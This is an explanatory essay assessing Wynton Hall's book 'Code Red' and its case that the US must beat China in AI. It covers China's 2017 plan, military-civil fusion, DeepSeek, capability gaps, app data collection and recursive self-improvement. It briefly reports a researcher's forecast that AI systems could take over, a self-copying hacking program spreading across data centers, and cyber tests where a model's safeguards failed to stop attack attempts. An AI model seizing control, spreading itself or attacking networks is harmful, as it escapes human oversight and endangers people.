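# Wynton Hall on the US–China race to control artificial intelligence

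## Wynton Hall, "Code Red" and his case that China seeks control of AI

Wynton Hall is an American conservative writer and longtime ghostwriter. He is social media director of the news site Breitbart and a distinguished fellow at Peter Schweizer's Government Accountability Institute, a private research group. Broadside Books published his book *Code Red: The Left, the Right, China, and the Race to Control AI* on March 17, 2026. In it, he argues that artificial intelligence will reshape American schools, jobs, faith and war, and that the United States is competing with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) over it.

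Hall wrote *Code Red* for American conservatives, and China is only one of the threats he warns them about. The bookseller Porchlight's page for the book lists seven things readers will learn, starting with "woke indoctrination" by AI systems. Beating China "without becoming China" is third. The first chapter is about political bias in American AI, according to *AI Race Is a Multifront War*, a write-up by Chicago's Morning Answer of Hall's interview with the host Dan Proft. To launch the book, Hall asked Google's Gemini which sitting senators had broken the platform's hate speech policy, and it named seven Republicans and no Democrats. It also wrongly counted JD Vance and Marco Rubio as sitting senators. Hall declined to rank the threats when Proft asked him to.

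No known independent review covers the China chapters. The bookseller's page includes praise from Schweizer, the journalist Michael Shellenberger, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had publicly responded to the Gemini test. None of their blurbs mentions Hall's claims about Beijing.

### The argument in outline

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Compute comes from AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Export controls are US rules that forbid selling such goods abroad or require a license to do so. A developer can keep a finished model on its own servers or publish its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. A model with published parameters is called open-weight,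 and anyone in any country can download and run it.

Put as an argument, Hall's case has four premises:

1. The CCP has planned since 2017 to dominate AI by 2030.
2. Whoever leads in AI gains decisive economic and military power, all the more if AI starts to improve itself (recursive self-improvement).
3. China is close behind, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, and it gains ground by spying and copying.
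4. American policy, including a ban on selling China the best chips, can keep the lead without copying China's methods.

Therefore the United States must win.

The claim about China's plan supplies the motive. Many countries have industries that are catching up with American ones without causing alarm, but a rival that plans to dominate by a set date is more threatening. This claim is also the easiest of the four to check, because the plan is a public document.

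### AlphaGo and the timing of the plan

Hall starts the story in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top player of the ancient Chinese game of Go, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Hall calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. Less than two months later, the Chinese government released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee told the same story well before *Code Red*, in his book *AI Superpowers*. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, another hawk, also tells it and adds that Chinese censors banned livestreams of the match.

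AlphaGo's March 2016 win over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, watched by a vast Chinese audience, is a likelier trigger for the plan than the Ke Jie match. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) treats the Lee match as a turning point and reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment". Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, wrote in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) that the central authorities had formally approved the drafting of the plan by July 2016, ten months before Ke Jie played. Fortune (2017), covering the Ke Jie match as it happened, noted that AI had already made its first appearance in the Chinese premier's annual work report. The plan was completed on July 8, 2017, six weeks after the Ke Jie match, which is very little time for a bureaucracy to negotiate a document that size from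 scratch.

Kania also points to influences other than a board game. One was the set of AI strategies that the Obama administration published in 2016. Another was Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, who in 2015 proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project and said he would welcome military money for it. The eventual plan resembled his proposal.

This matters little for Hall's premise, since Chinese planning began, if anything, earlier than he says. But it does change the picture of China's motive. In Hall's version, a proud regime is publicly humiliated and resolves to dominate. The longer record also includes a technology executive asking for subsidies, and officials reading Washington's strategy papers and worrying about falling behind.

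### What the plan commits China to

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the plan on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives goals for three dates. China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. By 2030 its AI theories, technologies and applications should all reach world-leading levels, making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center". The output target for the core AI industry rises from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030.

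Hall is right that China has had a plan since 2017 to be first in AI by 2030. The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and describes seizing a first-mover advantage and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". It also acknowledges that China then lacked major original results, high-end chips and enough top researchers.

One of the plan's six "focus tasks" is military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, data and facilities between civilian bodies and the armed forces (the translators write "military-civilian integration"). The State Council ordered regular channels between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry. AI was to give "strong support" to command and decision-making, military simulation and defense equipment. Civilian researchers were to be encouraged to join major defense projects, and defense technology was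 to be put to civilian use. The plan also requires the new AI research platforms to be open to joint military and civilian use. The fusion task takes up one paragraph, as do farming, elder care and the courts.

Hall goes further and describes the aim as "global military dominance". The plan contains neither those words nor any target for military superiority over the United States. In the Chicago's Morning Answer interview, Hall said that whoever achieves dominance in AI will have full-spectrum dominance on the battlefield, and that China has had an explicit plan since 2017 to achieve that dominance by 2030. The plan explicitly aims for a lead in AI, but the claim about battlefield dominance is Hall's own belief about what that lead would bring (the second premise above), and he presents it as the plan's stated goal. That makes the argument look stronger than it is, because he counts the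 same belief twice, as a forecast and as evidence of Chinese intent.

A government would not publish its war aims in a cabinet paper on technology policy, and there is better evidence for Hall's case elsewhere. Kania's article in The Diplomat lists three military or military-civil fusion bodies among those with an official role in carrying out the plan. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, write that China's top leaders believe closer ties between the civilian and defense sectors can help the People's Liberation Army (PLA) match and eventually surpass American military capabilities. That ambition is serious enough to worry an American planner. But "global" dominance is a further claim about what China would do with that strength, and nothing in the 2017 plan settles it.

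The plan is clearer about the CCP's wish to use AI to manage its own population than about its intentions for the rest of the world. It calls for AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and help maintain social stability, and for systems of monitoring and early warning.

### How far the plan steers Chinese companies

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a commentary by the plan's translators, was among the first to question whether it would be carried out. Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a child's list for Santa. He thought it said little about how to reach its goals beyond spending money, and that some phrases were there only to soothe rival departments. He still took it seriously because officials put political capital into such documents and funding follows. But he thought it was wrong to see the plan merely as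 a ploy for world domination, because its drafters were mostly preoccupied with domestic problems such as the cost of health care in an aging country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster added that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and saw AI as a way to stay relevant, a motive unrelated to the United States. They doubted that government planners would do much to lead AI development, since private companies had the data and could pay for the talent.

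Ding reached a similar view and listed "top-down and monolithic" among the myths about Chinese AI. He found that agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests and that the main immediate motive was economic. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared. One of the plan's principles, "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technical direction to companies.

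Still, Beijing has ways to influence companies. It picked a "national team" and assigned each member a field: self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent, and voice to iFlytek. Ding also describes government investment funds, party committees inside technology companies, and special shares that would give the state a say in running those companies. Matt Sheehan, writing for MacroPolo (2018), argued that AI has too many uses for central planning to work, so the plan had to rely on private companies, with local officials encouraging them. But he found the plan far more specific than China's recent five-year plans, sometimes specifying the percentage accuracy a system should reach.

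The plan therefore works mostly as a signal of what Beijing will reward. Such signals can move a lot of money, and not always sensibly. DigiChina's *Forum* on the country's 15th Five-Year Plan describes local governments that raced to build data centers to hit their targets, often without regard for whether the local grid could power them. The Five-Year Plan includes measures to stop this. In August 2025 the State Council issued an "AI+" policy to spread AI through the economy. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* Sheehan ranks the policy as less important than the 2017 plan but expects it to set off a similar chain of lesser policies. He gives cash-strapped local governments and slumping private investment as reasons it may not work.

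Herman's description of Chinese AI in his Hudson Institute essay as "centralized and regimented and entirely focused on a larger agenda" is hard to reconcile with any of this. The skeptical case also calls for some caution, because its most detailed accounts date from 2017 and 2018 and are better evidence of how the plan began than of how officials have run it since. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national AI strategies, still treats China's execution of its intended coordination across universities, firms and public services as a matter for further study.

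### Military-civil fusion in practice

Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, before the AI plan, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defense policy, though officials now use the term less in public. The best evidence on how it works in AI comes from McFaul and colleagues, who collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

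The old arms industry still leads, as eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with defense ties. But close to three-quarters of the 338 winners were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them young. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua seven. One private company, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is close to Beijing's ideal of fusion and is one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the Chinese military with a complete weapons system.

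The notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, a modest sum against a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The total excludes classified contracts, so the true figure is almost certainly higher. Some of the "private" companies probably have undisclosed state ties. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy brought the newcomers in. China's technology sector was also growing fast in those years, and private companies still face high barriers, especially in major weapons.

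The contract notices also give reason to doubt the common belief that fusion leaves Chinese companies no choice. The PLA holds thousands of tenders and pays the winners. It would have little reason to do so if, as Herman asserts in the Hudson Institute essay, Chinese law automatically gave it whatever private companies develop in AI. The Decoder, reporting on research into PLA procurement documents, describes subsidies and tax incentives that encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for military use. Companies may well face pressure behind closed doors that public tenders would not reveal. But the visible part of fusion looks a lot like ordinary defense contracting, with a growing number of small suppliers, the vast majority of which are under no American sanctions.

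## What the race is and what winning would mean

Hall's second premise is that the country that leads in AI gains decisive power. He sees the race as one between nations. When Proft raised a claim on Chicago's Morning Answer that Elon Musk's xAI would beat the other American laboratories, Hall replied that the more important question was whether the United States beats China. He gave two reasons, one economic and one military.

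### The economic prize

In April 2026 Hall said that the seven largest technology firms, all heavily invested in AI, make up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. In June he said 40 percent. The first figure is close to the seven firms' share of the index's value at the end of 2025. The second is closer to the ten largest companies' share at that time. He may have confused two common statistics, though share prices had also moved by June.

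Hall also said that AI was on track to attract $5 trillion of investment over two years, which looks high. Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony to a House committee for the Brookings Institution, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, put the combined spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for the year. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, put all American AI spending at over $1 trillion a year. Over two years, even that higher figure comes to only about two-fifths of Hall's.

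Hall's other economic evidence is the market's reaction to R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Hall has the figure right, but Nvidia regained that value within the year and then gained much more. It was worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall, and in May 2026 Chan put its value at roughly $5 trillion in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*.

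The crash is weak evidence of how much a Chinese lead would hurt the United States. Investors sold because R1 seemed to show that developers could build good models with far fewer chips than expected, and a cheap model from California could have caused the same panic. The S&P 500 figure has a similar weakness, because it measures how much Americans have invested in AI, and so how much they could lose from anything that disappoints investors, including American overspending. Hall sees this concentration of wealth in AI as a reason to move faster, but Graylin worries about overspending and sees it as a reason to spend less. He says a gigawatt of data center capacity cost $10 billion to $12 billion two or three years ago and now costs $45 billion to $50 billion, while the price companies can charge for a given quality of output keeps falling.

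China can take business from American firms. Chan reports that Chinese open-weight models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But Chinese developers won those users while American firms led at the frontier, by offering models that were good enough and nearly free.

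### The military prize

The "full-spectrum" dominance that Hall expects covers encryption, cybersecurity, missile systems and infrastructure. For example, a country with a model that finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them could break into an enemy's networks, read its secrets and shut down its power grid.

Many people believed this before Hall did. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes officials who think the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, might be able to take a rival's nuclear arsenal offline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

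Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics are left out of the argument. Graylin adds that even a brilliant system lacks facts that nobody has given it, and that it needs time to run experiments to learn new ones. He also doubts that either government would switch off the other's grid the day after it gained the ability, because each knows how the other would respond.

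These objections apply more strongly to the missiles on Hall's list than to the hacking. Better software can improve a missile's guidance, but somebody still has to build the missile. Hacking relies on software throughout, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already describes "dangerous" Chinese models in use for cyberattacks. An advantage in hacking is worth having, but unless it is enormous, it falls well short of dominance over a nuclear power that can still retaliate. Hall's case for an enormous advantage depends on recursive self-improvement.

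### How a small lead could become a permanent one

Hall describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as code that updates and improves itself. Researchers improve AI by thinking of a change, coding it, testing it and keeping what works. A model would first take over part of that work, which would help the lab find improvements sooner and use them to train a better model. The better model would take over more of the work and speed up the next improvements, and the cycle would repeat until people contributed little.

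A small lead could matter a lot if progress speeds up. If two labs' systems both double in ability every six months and one lab is three months behind, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If recursive self-improvement (RSI) shortens the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's system eight times as capable.

The description of Hall's June interview on a comedy podcast, Dangerous Laughter's *What Do We Win If We Beat China in the AI Race?*, makes a stronger claim, that whoever reaches RSI first "can never be caught". Those are the show's words, and the arithmetic in the example does not support them. The follower reaches every level of ability that the leader reached, three months later, so it catches up if progress ever levels off. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to use its three months to hold the follower back,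 by sabotage or force, or find a way to keep speeding up that the follower cannot repeat.

The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself. *Winning Arms Races*, a 2024 essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that once one country has AGI, others know that it is possible and can borrow, steal or imitate their way to it. Hall's third premise is that China gains ground by spying and copying, so he cannot easily dismiss this point or hold that a lead in AI would be permanent.

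Physical limits matter too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* includes a prediction that the time needed for innovation will shrink from months to "literally seconds". But training a frontier model takes weeks or months on an enormous number of chips, and a program cannot produce more chips in seconds. It may find ways to need fewer of them, which is why the speed of the loop is so hard to predict.

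### Whether the loop has started

The evidence from late 2026 on whether AI is speeding up AI development is mixed, even within one company. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

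Both accounts could be true. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The October account is better supported because it is based on measurements, but the field can change a lot in two months.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects the loop to be fast. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 10, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents the update as one of several reactions to a single report by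 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, so the new forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. His forecast is awkward for Hall because neither country would win if that happened. Bauschard makes the related point that if AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than factories, allies and armies, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

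Hall's argument also requires American labs to enter a loop of AI self-improvement well before Chinese labs do. In June, Vincent Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* on Chinese developers' efforts to close the gap in self-improving AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

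### Winning a race that has no finish line

In June 2026 Hall said that the race has no finish line. Taken literally, that conflicts with the idea of a leader whom nobody can catch, because the point at which catching up becomes impossible is a finish line, even if everyone keeps competing.

He can hold both views if he means them conditionally, and his April interview suggests he does, since he said dominance could come through recursive self-improvement or through "more near-term applications". If self-improvement runs away, the race ends when one side achieves it. If it doesn't, AI is a competition like shipbuilding, where a country stays ahead only as long as it keeps investing. "The United States must win" has a clear meaning in the first case, but in the second it means something closer to "the United States must never fall behind", which is a much longer and more expensive commitment.

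The two cases also call for different policies. A government that expects a finish line in 2027 should put nearly everything into its best models and care little about what China can manufacture by 2035. One that expects an endless contest should care a lot about power plants, skilled workers and allies. According to Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the research organization RAND recommends preparing for both. Under its "Freedom of Action" strategy, the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, including on technology to verify any future agreement. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, including races to bring AI into the economy and national security organizations, and argue that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win.

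### Nobody won electricity

A more basic objection is that "winning" is the wrong word for a technology like AI. James Lindsay, who hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that changed whole societies, and said he wasn't sure anyone had won the electricity race. Graylin agreed, saying that a new model tops the benchmarks every week or two and that the leader may spend ten or even a hundred times as much as a follower who arrives a few weeks or months later. He estimated that China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI, less than a tenth of what the US spends.

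Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, also said it "does not matter" which country gets there first. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* answers that "there is no second place", but this restates the hawkish view without defending it. A better reply is that nobody won steam power outright either, yet countries that industrialized late suffered for it, as China did when it faced British gunboats. Another is that AI, unlike electricity, may design better versions of itself.

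The reply from history is sound, but it implies that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. The reply from self-improvement does support a race to the frontier, but only if the self-improvement loop is fast and its benefits are hard to copy.

### Whether China is running the same race

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to raise output in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and that AGI is not their goal. He said Chinese companies are in several races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get people to use them, and to put AI into robots and vehicles. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The spending also fits his account, as Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

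China's response to the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip that Washington allows it to buy under license, is further evidence. Bessent described a "paucity of orders". Graylin argues that a country racing to build AGI would have bought the chips, since they are about twice as good as Huawei's. China chose to give its own chipmakers customers, even if that delayed it by a few months.

A hawk can answer that China's priorities are partly a result of American pressure. Chan says that Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency largely because they lack chips and capital. On this view, if the US lifted its export controls, the Chinese companies that already talk about AGI, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, would pursue it harder. China's refusal of the H200 counts against this, but it also suggests that the government will accept a delay now to be free of American chips later, which would not reassure a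 hawk. Modest goals don't make China harmless either. Chan notes that its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack, and a drone doesn't need the most advanced model.

Chan therefore revises Hall's idea of the race more than he rejects it. He supports export controls and wants the United States to keep its lead in frontier AI. He even says the winner will be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains, a definition under which the United States could build the world's best models and still lose.

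### Whether racing defeats itself

Robert Wright, who wrote *The God Test*, thinks the race itself is the danger. In Rozenshtein and Wright's *Scaling Laws* conversation (2026), he draws on "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a third author. If two nuclear powers both believe superintelligence will bring total dominance, then as one gets close to it, the other has a strong reason to act before it is too late, possibly with a military strike. The danger exists even if the belief is false, as long as both governments hold it. On this account, the more people Hall persuades of his second premise, in Beijing as well as in Washington, the more dangerous the end of the race becomes.

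Wright also argues that national policy cannot keep a country safe from some of the worst uses of AI. A terrorist could use a model to design a pathogen, or a self-copying hacking program could spread between data centers across borders. A country would need to know that certain things are not happening in other countries, but rivals in a race have strong reasons to hide what they are doing. Wright questions whether China wants to impose its system on anyone, pointing out that it has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has done so repeatedly.

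Alan Rozenshtein, who hosted Wright, put the hawks' case to him. Even the most extreme hawks would welcome cooperation if it were possible, just as the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have been glad to see the bombs go. Each side would rather slow down together than race, but its greatest fear is slowing down alone. Without a way to check on each other, both keep racing. Wright answers that formal inspection won't be enough and that the two countries need the kind of knowledge that comes from being on good terms. That may be right, but it offers little to a government that has to decide this year whether to trust Beijing. China's record since 1979 doesn't settle that question either, because for most of that time China was much weaker than it is now.

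### A deal with Beijing

The Trump administration has sided with the hawks on slowing down. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has rejected a slowdown deal with China. The usual argument is that China won't slow down if America does. Graylin calls this "complete BS", because China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States or Europe. China's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. But those checks cover safety and political messaging, so they don't show that China would stop training stronger models. Graylin himself says that regulation has not slowed China down much.

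Hall objects more broadly to global AI governance, which he calls a "power grab". The White House also opposes it. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the administration pushes back against it at the United Nations and the G7, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Wright concedes that centralized power is always dangerous, especially with AI, and that a world authority that turned totalitarian would have no rival to check it. He wants rules that leave as much as possible to individual nations, and he notes that the United States and China could do a lot without any global body.

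The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate a little on AI safety. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American labs still needed to keep their lead, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

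Hall's "power grab" charge does not apply to arrangements like these, which create no new authority and leave the president in command. But they have little substance. jacquesthibs observes that China's own record of the November meeting is short and adds little detail. There are signs of worry in Beijing too. Four days before Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", an article in the CCP's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

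## Chinese capabilities, DeepSeek and the charge of spying

Hall's third premise is that China is close behind the United States and is catching up by spying and copying. This premise combines four claims that need different evidence: Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, Chinese apps collect Americans' data, Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American models, and China steals secrets. Hall makes the broad charge, but the detailed evidence comes from others, mainly security researchers, a congressional committee, American AI labs and government agencies.

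### How far behind the Chinese models are

In April 2026 Hall put the American lead at six months to three years. The usual way to measure this lead is to find when an American model first scored as high as a given Chinese model on the same test. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, a lead about half as long as Hall's lowest estimate.

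The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. It grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, so an average is more informative than the lag on any one day. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. DeepSeek's R1, which set off the crash in Nvidia's shares, was 130 days behind at release, by Raschka's count. The two main Kimi models of 2026 are much less famous, but both had a shorter lag at release.

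The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index built only from hacking and security tests. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, slightly above an OpenAI model from March and slightly below one from April. The best American models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar lag with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two slightly older Chinese models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

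The longest recent estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On well-known mathematics contests, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent, close to the best American model. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent, against 78 percent for the best American model. A developer can tune a model for well-known tests, and their questions can leak into its training data, but neither is likely with a test the developer has never seen. CAISI also committed to its tests before it saw the results. Overall, the best American model had about twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task.

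These estimates cover different models, months and skills, so they conflict less than they seem to. Three months probably understates how far Chinese models lag on unfamiliar work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. American labs have stronger models than they have released, and Chinese labs may too.

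The lower end of Hall's range is therefore reasonable, but three years is too long. Three years before he spoke, the best American model was GPT-4. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The correction helps his argument, which depends on China being close behind.

A model that trails by half a year can still do damage. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes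 a separate test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download such a model, including criminals with no link to Beijing.

Test scores also leave out how many copies of a model a country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If AI systems start doing most AI research, the number of copies running could matter more than a lead of a few months in model quality.

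### Where the researchers work

Hall also says that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are Chinese, that China produces nearly twice as many AI PhDs as the United States, and that in 2022 it awarded nearly six times as many bachelor's degrees in science and engineering.

The first figure matches a well-known MacroPolo count of researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the researchers MacroPolo classed as the top fifth of the field, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China. But 42 percent of the top fifth worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. Among the top 2 percent, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China. So at the time of the count, many of the people in Hall's statistic were working on the American side of the race he describes.

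The trend supports Hall's argument more than the figures for a single year do. In 2019, 59 percent of the top fifth of AI researchers worked in the United States and 11 percent in China. DeepSeek also shows that a Chinese lab does not have to depend on researchers trained in the United States. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China.

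The degree figures are less reliable. Few universities award a doctorate in "AI", so any count depends on which theses qualify. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that China would soon produce nearly twice as many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States. That makes Hall's ratio plausible for AI but doesn't establish it. According to the US National Science Board, China awarded 22 percent of the world's bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2014, and the United States awarded 10 percent. The board counts psychology and the social sciences, which are popular in America. Growth since 2014 could hardly have raised that two-to-one ratio to six to one, so Hall's figure probably uses a narrower definition of science.

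### What the apps collect

Hall told the Daily Mail that DeepSeek and TikTok are "Trojan horses". Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, had already used the phrase for TikTok in 2023, according to The Star's *US spy agency cyber chief warns TikTok is China's 'Trojan horse'* (2023). Joyce did not think TikTok was an immediate threat, but he was worried about an incident "five, 10 or 20" years away.

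In the one well-documented case of abuse at TikTok, its Chinese parent, ByteDance, admitted in December 2022 that employees had used the app's data to look for journalists' sources. They were trying to trace leaks from the company. No evidence emerged that the Chinese government was involved, but the case showed that staff could misuse the data. Since January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance has a minority stake has run TikTok in the United States. Hall's charge fits the old arrangement better than the new one, although ownership matters less than how well the venture keeps ByteDance away from the data.

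DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy, and Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. The data includes whatever people type into the chatbot. DeepSeek may also receive hashed email addresses, phone numbers and cookie identifiers, as well as information from Google or Apple if a user signs up through them, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* briefing. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the mobile security company NowSecure had examined DeepSeek's iPhone app and found that it sent some data without encryption. NowSecure's Andrew Hoog could not tell whether the lapses were cultural, ordered by China or a deliberate choice.

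The most alarming finding came from Feroot Security, a Canadian company that in early 2025 deciphered code on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the United States had barred from its market. Good Morning America (2025) reported this as a "built-in capability to send user data directly to the Chinese government". The Associated Press was more careful in a story carried by Fortune (2025). Two outside experts confirmed the code was there, but nobody saw it send anything to China Mobile during test logins in North America. The researchers could not rule out that it did for other users, and they had not examined the phone app. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not reply to the agency's questions.

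In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, slants its answers to suit the CCP, and probably copied American models. The claim about China Mobile goes beyond what the login tests showed. But it hardly changes the risk, because DeepSeek openly stores the data in China, where any company secrets a user types into the chatbot are within reach of the Chinese state.

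No public evidence shows that Chinese intelligence has used DeepSeek's data. Such use would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Joseph Lin (2026) argues that Beijing has moved from ordinary espionage to collecting data in bulk for intelligence, AI and war. If he is right, a chatbot's records would be useful in bulk even if no single conversation was. Lin runs Twenty Technologies, a company that works in this field.

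### Using DeepSeek without DeepSeek

The privacy problem comes from DeepSeek's app and website, and people can use its models without either. Software on the user's machine converts a question into numbers, runs them through calculations with the downloaded weights, and converts the result back into words. A computer can do all of this without internet access. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so companies usually rent it. CAISI, for example, ran V4 on rented Nvidia chips. The company that rents out the hardware may be able to see the questions, but DeepSeek can't.

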